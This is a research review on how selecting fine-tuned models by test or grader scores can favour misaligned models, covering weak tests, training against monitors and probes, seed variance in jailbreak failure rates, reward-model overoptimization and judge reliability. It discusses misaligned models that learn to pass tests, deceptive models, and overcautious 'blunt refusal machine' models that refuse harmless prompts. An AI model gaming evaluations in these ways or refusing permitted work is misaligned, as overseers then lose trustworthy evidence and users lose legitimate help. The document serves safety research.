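Several weak tests could make up for the lack of a strong one. For example, seven tests might each pass 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, with independent errors. A model that passes all seven would then have a 56% chance of being aligned, even if only 1% of candidates are. Finding one that passes would take about 118 runs on average, which might be practical for small fine-tuning runs but not for the largest models. Seven judge models with similar biases would give much weaker evidence than seven independent tests.

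The cost of runs matters even in the original example, because a developer who can afford only three has a 55% chance that none passes. If the developer releases one of the failures anyway, that model has a 1.2% chance of being aligned.

### Searches that learn from their failures

Real developers rarely pick the next idea at random, because they learn from earlier scores. Suppose a developer repairs each failing model until it passes. If the repairs never change the model's real aims, every run eventually passes and 10% are aligned, the same result as training on the test with t = 0. The developer's repairs optimize the model to pass the test, even though the test is never used to compute a gradient.

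MacDermott agrees that ordinary model selection works partly like this, but thinks it is closer to random retrying than to gradient descent. That seems right for a developer who switches to a different data mixture after a failure, but less convincing for one who writes new training examples that resemble the failed test items.

In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a similar criticism of Anthropic's published safety assessment of its Claude 4 models. As nostalgebraist understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model and used the results to steer training until most of them passed. The released model might then be a "lucky roll" that passed those particular tests but would fail similar ones.

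Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. One said that the team hadn't iterated very hard against the assessment and hadn't meant it as proof that the model was safe. The other acknowledged that the tests used to guide training weren't completely separate from those used to judge the result, but said that the team relied less on tests that had already informed training. This co-author also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. Earlier snapshots are useful evidence because they show how a model behaved before anyone fixed its problems.

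Developers sometimes reject a finished model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. MacDermott's calculation would apply to a successor if OpenAI started again with a different idea. If OpenAI instead patched whatever the tests had caught, passing the tests later would be weaker evidence.

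### Training on one test and selecting with another

Another objection is that no test is completely separate from training. Ordinary fine-tuning already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, including answers that a similar judge would like, so a test can lose some of its value even if the developer never deliberately trained on it. How much value remains depends on how often models that get past the training signal also get past the test.

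Suppose a developer has two tests, A and B, that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. Suppose also that when misaligned runs fail A, training on A makes 30% of them aligned and teaches the rest to pass A while staying misaligned.

| Procedure | Average number of runs | Released models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Train on A, release the first model | 1 | 34% |
| Select with A | 5.6 | 50% |
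| Select with A and B | 11.1 | 90% |
| Train on A, select with B | 2.7 | 82% |
| Train on A, select with B, but half of misaligned models now pass B | 1.6 | 48% |

If B keeps its accuracy, training on A and selecting with B is almost as good as selecting with both, and takes about a quarter as many runs. If learning to pass A also helps misaligned models pass B, most of the benefit disappears. The developer gets no warning of this, because more models pass.

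*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends keeping some tests out of training, preferably ones that fail in different ways from those used in training. It quotes an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A developer who trains against a probe with fixed weights can probably train a new one afterwards to use as a test. Updating the probe throughout training is riskier, because the model may lose the internal patterns that any probe of this kind would need.

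Training can even make passing a test evidence against alignment. Suppose a developer rewards models for admitting few mistakes. This may be harder for an honest model with small flaws than for a dishonest one. If 80% of aligned models and 95% of misaligned models pass after training, a pass lowers the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to 8.6%.

### From a pass mark to the top score

With a pass-or-fail test, a larger sweep does no harm. The winner is a random pick from the models that passed, so in MacDermott's example its chance of being aligned levels off at 50%. But most graders give a range of scores, and developers keep the model with the highest score.

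Suppose that 10% of runs are aligned and that scores in each group follow a bell curve. Aligned runs have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while misaligned runs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Misaligned runs' scores might vary more because some of these runs behave badly in obvious ways while others have habits that the grader overrates. An aligned run outscores a misaligned one 71% of the time, so the grader is useful for comparing two typical runs.

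Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the odds that a run with score x is aligned:

odds = (1/9) × 1.5 × exp(x²/4.5 − (x−1)²/2)

The exponent is highest at x = 1.8, where the chance of alignment is 20%. Above that, the x² terms dominate and the chance falls.

| Score | Chance of alignment at exactly this score | Chance of alignment at or above it | Average number of runs needed to reach it |
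|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 17% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 44 |
| 4 | 6% | 4% | 279 |

A run that scores above about 3.5 is less likely to be aligned than a run picked at random. A pass mark that is too strict therefore gives no protection. With a pass mark of 3, the developer trains 44 runs on average to get one that passes, and that run has the same 10% chance of being aligned as a run picked at random.

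For a sweep of n independent runs, integrating over the possible winning scores gives the chance that the winner is aligned:

| Runs (n) | Median winning score | Chance that the winner is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 13.8% |
| 8 | 2.1 | 16.8% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 15.5% |
| 64 | 3.4 | 10.4% |
| 512 | 4.5 | 3.7% |

The best sweep size is seven or eight runs. With 64, the winner is hardly more likely to be aligned than a random run, and with 512 it is much less likely. The winning score keeps rising as the sweep gets larger. A developer who instead accepted the first run to score at least 1.1 would have an 18% chance of getting an aligned model, after about four runs on average.

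### The condition on the upper tails

The general rule depends on how quickly each group thins out as the score rises. Let A(c) be the fraction of aligned runs that score at least c, and M(c) the fraction of misaligned runs that do. Then

odds of alignment at or above c = odds before × A(c)/M(c)

Raising the pass mark slightly removes some of the remaining aligned runs and some of the remaining misaligned ones. The fraction of each group removed per point is that group's hazard rate at that score. The odds that a passing run is aligned improve if the hazard rate is lower for aligned runs than for misaligned ones.

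Shiu and Gatsonis (2008), in *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, derived this condition for medical tests, where the reliability of a positive result is the probability that the patient has the disease. They also showed that if the two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and the diseased group has the higher average, a stricter cut-off always makes a positive result more reliable. If the diseased group has the smaller spread, reliability rises to a single peak and then falls as the cut-off gets stricter. Aligned runs correspond to the diseased group here, and the peak is at a score of about 1.1.

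A larger sweep is always better if the density of aligned scores divided by the density of misaligned scores keeps rising with the score, because a higher winning score is then always stronger evidence of alignment. If both groups in the example had a standard deviation of 1, a run that scored 4 would have a 79% chance of being aligned, instead of 6%.

For extremely large sweeps, only the limit of A(c)/M(c) matters. The winner is almost certain to be misaligned if the ratio tends to zero, and aligned if it grows without limit. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the winner of a large enough sweep almost certainly comes from the group with the larger spread, regardless of the base rate or the gap between the averages.

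The gap does affect how soon the decline begins. If aligned runs averaged 3 instead of 1, the chance of alignment would peak at 86%, at a score of 5.4. A sweep would need roughly 700 runs before its winner was more likely than not to score above that. A grader that separates the groups well can therefore be safe at every affordable sweep size, even if it would fail in larger sweeps.

### Whether real graders behave like this

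Evidence from radiology counts against the example. Researchers there often plot a test's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the cut-off changes. Two bell curves with unequal spreads produce a "hook" at one end of the plot, where the test does worse than chance. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, cite work by Pan and Metz, who noted that such hooks don't appear in curves fitted to reliable data, which suggests that real radiology readings don't have them.

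But a hook could be hard to see in an ordinary validation study. In the example, the grader does worse than chance only with a cut-off above 3, and just 2.3% of each group scores that high. A large sweep picks its winner from this range, but a study with 100 aligned and 100 misaligned runs would contain only about two of each there, too few to reveal the problem.

Unequal spreads can also distort a choice when the groups are equally good. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models hiring from two groups with the same distribution of true quality, where the estimates of quality are right on average but noisier for one group. Picking the highest estimates over-represents the noisier group whenever fewer than half of the candidates are selected. For instance, if the groups are the same size, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and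 the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, about 94% of the top 2% of estimates come from the noisier group.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting the same fraction of each group raises the average quality of those selected. Developers don't know how aligned each run is, but they can group runs by recipe. If one family of recipes gives more erratic scores, the developer could shortlist the top tenth of each family and have people review the shortlist. If the review reveals true quality, selecting equal fractions helps when the shortlist is only slightly longer than the final selection or includes most of the candidates, but it can do some harm in between.

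## Measurements: how much fine-tuning runs differ from one another

The calculations so far used invented figures for how much runs differ, such as a standard deviation of 3 points. Selection has no effect if runs are identical, so how much a sweep can change depends on the real differences between them. In small open models, changing the seed usually moves a safety score by a few points, while changing the training data can move it by 20 or more.

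### Runs that differ only in their seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the training data). They used a judge model to count how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled. Seeds differed most for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, when the model trained with one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model trained with another fulfilled 82%.

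If scores follow a bell curve, a 9-point range among five of them suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. That is probably too high for a typical setting, because the 9-point range was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and epoch. Some of that range is also measurement noise, since the models apparently sampled their answers at random in this comparison, which could add a standard deviation of up to 2 points to each score.

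*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives more precise figures, for 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models cover 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining runs per corpus and two post-training seeds per base model. (The paper's term "data recipes" refers to these corpora, not to fine-tuning recipes.) Every model had the same safety training and answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. The WildGuard classifier classified each answer as a refusal or not, and any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a failure.

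| Source of difference | Share of variance in failure rate (95% interval) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 49% (12–70%) | 3.5 |
| Base model (pretraining run) | 32% (16–59%) | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed | 19% (11–37%) | 2.1 |

The intervals are wide, so even the order of the three is uncertain. Only the last row matters for a developer who starts every run from the same model. Each model gave more than 64,000 answers, so random sampling of answers contributes at most about 0.2 points. The 2.1 points are therefore a lasting difference between runs, although part of it could be WildGuard's bias.

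When a developer keeps the weights from a run with a lucky seed, the seed's effect stays in those weights, so it counts towards quality or bias rather than noise. That effect is lost if the developer retrains with the winning recipe and a new seed. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, says that scores varied noticeably with the seed in one stage of training, so the team kept the weights from the best single run at each model size.

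### How often a model fails and which prompts it fails on

Across the same 150 models, the post-training seed accounts for about a fifth of the variance in failure rates but hardly changes which prompts cause failures. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the per-prompt failure rates, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 between models that differed only in their post-training seed, 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same corpus, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different corpora.

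Both can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall failure rate. Suppose one model fails on three prompts 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and another fails on them 25%, 55% and 85%. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second model fails 5 percentage points more often on every prompt. A new post-training seed mostly has this kind of effect, making the model somewhat more or less willing to comply in general.

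A smaller experiment in the same paper ran the DPO stage with three seeds, starting each time from the same partly trained version of OLMo 2 1B. On a set of jailbreaks written by people, the three models refused 56%, 50% and 51% of prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, they refused 37%, 30% and 31%. The first seed gave the most refusals on all seven prompt sets, so a grader that rewarded refusals of harmful requests would pick the most overcautious of the three models. A repeat of the first run with the same seed came within 1.6 percentage points on every set, so most of the gap comes from the seed rather than from small unpredictable differences in how GPUs add numbers.

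Models from different training runs share only some of their failures. Of the prompts that succeed against one model in at least 90% of attempts, 75% also reach that rate against a model with a different post-training seed, and 61% against a model from a different pretraining run. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates is the same for both models in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

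Outside safety, too, the same items tend to be hard across seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a contest entry that its developers retrained with three new seeds. Models that differed only in seed differed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions, and mostly the same items were hard for each. With the original seed, the score had risen steadily as training data was added, but the average over the new seeds was flat.

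### Recipes and epochs

Changing the fine-tuning data can change both how often a model fails and on which prompts. In another experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* replaced the safety examples in the fine-tuning data with the same number from other public sources. For base models from the main corpus, the average failure rate fell from 49% to 25%. The prompt-by-prompt correlation between models with the old and new safety data was only 0.558, even when both came from the same pretraining run. Almost all of the shortfall in correlation was on prompts from WildJailbreak, possibly because the old safety data included training prompts from the same source.

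López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda while still answering other questions about politics. They compared many mixes of training data and trained three of them with two seeds each. After 12 epochs the results were as follows, averaged over the two seeds:

| Training data | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Gap between seeds (points) | Refusals of harmless prompts | Gap between seeds (points) |
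|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0.2% | 0.1 | 70.0% | 3.2 |
| Refusals and the model's own answers to general prompts | 20.6% | 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| Refusals, answers from an outside dataset and harmless political questions | 19.0% | 0.4 | 9.0% | 0.4 |

Across all epochs, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless prompts. The refusal test has 250 prompts, so sampling noise alone can give the difference between two models a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. Two seeds are also too few to estimate the spread between runs. But the gaps between mixes are far larger than both the seed gaps and the sampling noise.

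A grader that measured only unsafe answers would rank the first mix highest, which produces what López-Ávila and colleagues call "a blunt refusal machine". Extremal Goodhart can therefore occur without a huge sweep. Three ordinary choices of training data were enough here because one contained only refusals.

The effect of the epoch depended on the data mix. In runs whose data included general answers as well as refusals, the rate of unsafe answers typically varied by about 11 points between epochs. In runs trained only on refusals, it varied by less than 1 point because there were hardly any unsafe answers. Later checkpoints tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts but give more unsafe answers, though not in every run. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued. Saving checkpoints may therefore give a safety grader more variation to select from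 than the 3.5-point gap in accuracy within a typical run suggests.

Some changes to a recipe make little difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. They tried different learning schedules on one such dataset and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. A safety grader choosing among runs from a sweep over those schedules would have had few differences to select on.

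The starting model can affect the results even when the fine-tuning recipe stays the same. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one pretraining run that differ only in the last portion of their data. The branches refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but the same further training then reduced their refusal rates by different amounts. A developer who includes several base checkpoints in a sweep adds this variation to the differences between runs.

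### Occasional collapses

A standard deviation can mislead if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they measured from changing the data or recipe. In the low run, the logic score dropped by about 20 points, and 41% of answers lacked the requested final line.

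Three runs can't establish how common such collapses are. Suppose that one run in three scores 8 points lower than the others, which all score the same. The best of 64 runs would then score only 2.7 points above average, because selection could only avoid the collapsed runs. A bell curve with the same standard deviation, 3.8 points, would predict a gain of 8.8 points.

Other capability tests show how much the spread depends on the task:

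- *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1 point for tool use, over five seeds on each of three models.
- For models that AI research agents had trained, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) gives mostly 1 to 3 points over three seeds, with a maximum of 6.9 on programming.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning, puts the figure at about 5 points. At that level, a developer would need about 99 seeds per recipe to reliably detect a 2-point improvement.

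None of these is a safety score, so they are only a rough guide to what a safety grader would see.

### Differences that are only measurement noise

A model can also change its answer without retraining. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one of three labels: refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The weights never changed, so this variation is measurement noise and not a difference between runs.

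Temperature explains part of the variation. Over the five seeds, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label at temperature 1, and 5% to 12% still did at temperature 0, where answers should barely vary. The judge's inconsistency caused some of the changes, including at least 9 of 81 for one model at temperature 0.

An average score changes much less than these percentages, because label changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose 24% of items change label at least once in five attempts. If the labels are pass or fail, two attempts differ on at most about 14% of items. On a 400-item test with one answer per item, the noise in the average score then has a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 points. This could still change the ranking of seeds that differ by 2 points, but it would hardly affect a choice between recipes 20 points apart.

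The noise varies by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 89% of prompts about copyright had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A developer who uses HarmBench, with its many copyright items, could reduce the noise by sampling those items more often than the rest.

### What this leaves for a sweep to select

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the best of 64 seeds would on average have a failure rate 4.9 points below the mean. Changing the safety data lowered the rate by 24 points, or more than 11 standard deviations, which no feasible number of seeds could match. Selecting among seeds alone can therefore change the result much less, for better or worse, than selecting among sets of training data. The standard deviation of 3 points in the earlier worked examples is plausible for seeds but probably much too small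 for a varied set of data mixes.

Candidates from a seed-only sweep may also share the same weaknesses. Choosing the best of them can lower the overall failure rate, but the chosen model may still fail most often on much the same prompts. A developer who wants candidates with different weaknesses has to change the data or the base model. Even then, all the candidates will share some failures, as the correlation of 0.779 between models from different corpora shows.

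The formula for the effective number of candidates uses the correlation between runs' total scores. The 0.984 figure compares two models across prompts, so it is the wrong input. Runs with different seeds can fail on almost all the same prompts and still have independent deviations in their total scores.

### What remains unmeasured

In the safety studies that repeat training with different seeds, the open models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed results come from models with 1 billion. Frontier models may vary less because they are trained on more data, or differently because their training has more stages. The existing results show no clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated to them. Among twelve models from one corpus, the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates was about 6 points at 150 million parameters, 14 at 300 million and 6 at 1 billion.

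The samples are also too small to reveal rare abnormal runs. If five runs all look normal, up to 45% of runs could still be abnormal, at 95% confidence. Many studies don't repeat runs at all. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data, but with one seed each, so it can't separate the effect of the data from luck.

The largest gap is that the measured spreads combine variation in true quality with variation in grader bias, while the theory requires a separate estimate of each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model they were judging, but those models were quite different from one another, and runs from one starting model may vary less in how they mislead a judge.

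The human checks in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* come closest to a direct estimate. In one check of 400 answers sampled from all 150 models, WildGuard labelled 55% as failures, while people labelled 30% as failures. The sample had fewer than three answers per model, too few to show whether WildGuard's overcount varied between runs.

A second check had people label about 290 usable answers from each of four models, made from two base models with two post-training seeds each:

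| Base model and seed | Failures according to WildGuard | Failures according to people | Overcount (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1, seed 1 | 49.3% | 26.7% | 22.6 |
| Base 1, seed 2 | 45.3% | 28.6% | 16.7 |
| Base 2, seed 1 | 49.3% | 33.9% | 15.4 |
| Base 2, seed 2 | 47.0% | 31.4% | 15.6 |

The second model has the best WildGuard score, but people found the fewest failures in the first, which tied for last on WildGuard. Grader bias that differs between runs would produce this pattern, but each overcount has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so chance could explain most of the variation. At the error rate in the first check, measuring one run's bias with a standard error of 2 points would take about 500 human labels, or 32,000 for a sweep of 64 runs.

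## Controlled experiments that keep the best-scoring candidate

To measure how much of a winner's lead is real, researchers need a second, more trustworthy score for every candidate. That is expensive for fine-tuned models, so they have mostly experimented on candidates that cost less to make: responses to a prompt, written instructions, and programs that alter training images. None of the experiments below selects among finished fine-tuning runs of a language model. Their findings on small test sets, and on graders that can't separate similar candidates, should still apply to such runs, because both follow from the arithmetic of picking a top score. The point at which more selection starts to do harm will probably differ, because it depends on the candidates and the grader.

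### Picking responses with a flawed grader

The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. This "gold" model defined which answers were good. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

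One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a very small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 1,000 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve:

gold score = d × (α − β·d), where d = √KL

The gold score here is the gain over a random answer. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. The slope of the curve is α − 2β·d, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain is back to zero.

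The peak has no universal location, because α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose it comes at 4 nats. The curve then gives these gains:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | Gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 148 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 98% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

The curve falls very little when n is three or four times its value at the peak, because KL divergence grows so slowly with n. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

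Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy score could not make the gold score fall. The paper attributes the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because heavy selection favors answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The same rise and fall could occur in a sweep of fine-tuning runs, but a developer would have to measure α and β for those runs.

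### How much selection a grader's training data can support

The 2022 experiment found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the permitted KL divergence.

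The argument combines two limits. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The first limit is the familiar one: a shift of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this simplified model they carry no information about any other response. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the grader can at best pick the top one of about 2pM, which gains at most

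σ × √(2·ln(1 + 2pM))

Whichever limit is lower applies, so the permitted divergence should grow in step with log(pM). Allowing less divergence leaves some of what the grader has learned unused, and allowing more only adds a risk of exploiting the grader's errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, but it fitted significantly worse for the two larger proxies. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the returns to extra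 data diminish quickly.

The formula doesn't apply directly to a sweep. A judge model that follows written instructions has no M, and the equivalent training data would be comparisons between finished runs, which few developers have. But the counting argument still holds for a sweep. Selection can only use the information in the grader's scores, so training more runs can't make up for scores that contain little information about how the candidates differ.

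### Judges that look accurate but choose badly

A grader can do well in validation and still be poor at picking the best candidate. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers, all from large Llama models, to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Over the whole dataset, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. But choosing the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect grader would have given. That answer was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

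Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and the judge gave those answers low scores. This raises the correlation but does not help choose among four answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied.

If scores and quality follow bell curves, the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves is equal to the correlation between score and quality among the candidates, for any n. Five judges that Landesberg tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts come close to this rule:

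| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg points out that overall agreement can be the right check when the goal is to rank whole models. All runs in a sweep answer the same items, so item difficulty cancels out, and averaging over hundreds of items removes most ties.

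The problem recurs if the developer validated the judge on models that differ more in quality than the runs do. In Landesberg's data, adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points among publicly available models and 2 points among the runs in a sweep, and the judge's errors are the same size as in the worked example (2 points of bias and 1 of noise). The correlation between score and quality is then 0.99 for the public models and 0.67 for the runs, so a developer who had seen only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the judge can rank the runs.

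Runs that differ only in their seed are the extreme case. The nearest equivalent in Landesberg's experiments is a pilot in which one model gave several answers to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. The pilot used just 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very uncertain.

Asking the judge which of two answers is better, instead of having it score each separately, can improve selection. In a test with two answers, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, though some of the pairs were easy. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparisons did worse than separate scores. Comparing every pair of 64 runs on 400 items would take about 806,000 judgements. Comparing each run only with the starting model would take 25,600, the same number as scoring each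 answer once.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each loop starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The loop uses the same selection items in all 20 generations.

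Another 600 items, which the loop never uses, measure how good each instruction really is. Scores come from an answer key, so judge bias doesn't affect them. When an instruction scores higher on the selection set than on the 600 held-out items, the difference is mostly because the loop selects instructions that scored well by luck.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running the main study. It covered three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each combination of model, task and rule had eight seeds. With greedy acceptance, the results in percentage points were:

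| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by, 16 items | Final score too high by, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The improvement was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. On Banking77, the 16-item loops appeared to gain 12.5 points while the model became very slightly worse.

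Larger selection sets made the final score less inflated on every task, but they produced clearly better instructions only on TREC. They also required 16 times as many evaluations.

Most developers start from something better than a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang ran loops on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 were real.

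These sizes won't carry over directly to fine-tuning, where developers often have hundreds of test items. A test with 400 items has a fifth of the noise of one with 16. But a developer who ranks runs on a few dozen long, expensive tasks will have much the same problem with noise as these loops. Using a judge in place of an answer key would add grader bias to that noise.

### Later changes that mostly do harm

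In some of their loops, Hu and Tang used the held-out items to score every new instruction, even the ones the loop rejected. The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-generation versions beat the original instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% of new versions beat the instruction they were meant to replace, and on average they lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Later versions written by stronger models were hardly any better.

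Repeated rounds of fine-tuning could run into the same problem. In the earlier five-round example, each round's runs were on average as good as the model they started from, and the predicted real gain was 15.6 points. If instead the average run is 4 points worse than its starting model from the second round on, each of those rounds loses about 0.9 points of true quality. After five rounds, the winner is about 0.4 points worse than the average run of the first sweep, but its score is 16 points higher, almost entirely because of grader bias. The winner outscores its starting model by about 3 points in each round, so the developer has no obvious reason to stop.

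Nobody has shown that later rounds of fine-tuning are as harmful as later rewrites of an instruction. A developer can check for harm by comparing the average run with the starting model on held-out items.

### Lucky incumbents and stricter rules

An instruction that wins on 16 items has probably been lucky on those items. If the loop keeps using the same items, the instruction keeps its inflated score, and any new version has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". It would make the loop reject some real improvements, but also many harmful changes.

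Their data are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. With 16 items, selection scores overstated the gain from instructions adopted in the first generation by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 the bell-curve model predicts. For instructions that replaced an earlier winner, the scores overstated the gain by only 5.2 points, while the model predicts 9.7 for a fresh set of items. In late generations, only 1.7% of new versions beat the current instruction on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. However, almost all of the apparent improvements on the held-out items were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within the error of a 600-item test.

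Hu and Tang also tried drawing new selection items in every generation. Over three runs, the loops adopted twice as many changes as before, the harmful share rose from 25% to 39%, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. This small exploratory test covered only one setting, but it complicates the advice to use new items in every round. New items keep luck from accumulating across rounds, but they also give each harmful change another chance to be adopted by luck.

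Stricter rules for adopting a change seem like the natural remedy. The main study compared greedy acceptance with three of them:

- McNemar's test, which requires a statistically significant win on the items where the old and new instructions differ.
- A Bayesian rule, which shrinks each measured gain using what a pilot study found about typical changes.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the winner on half of the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half.

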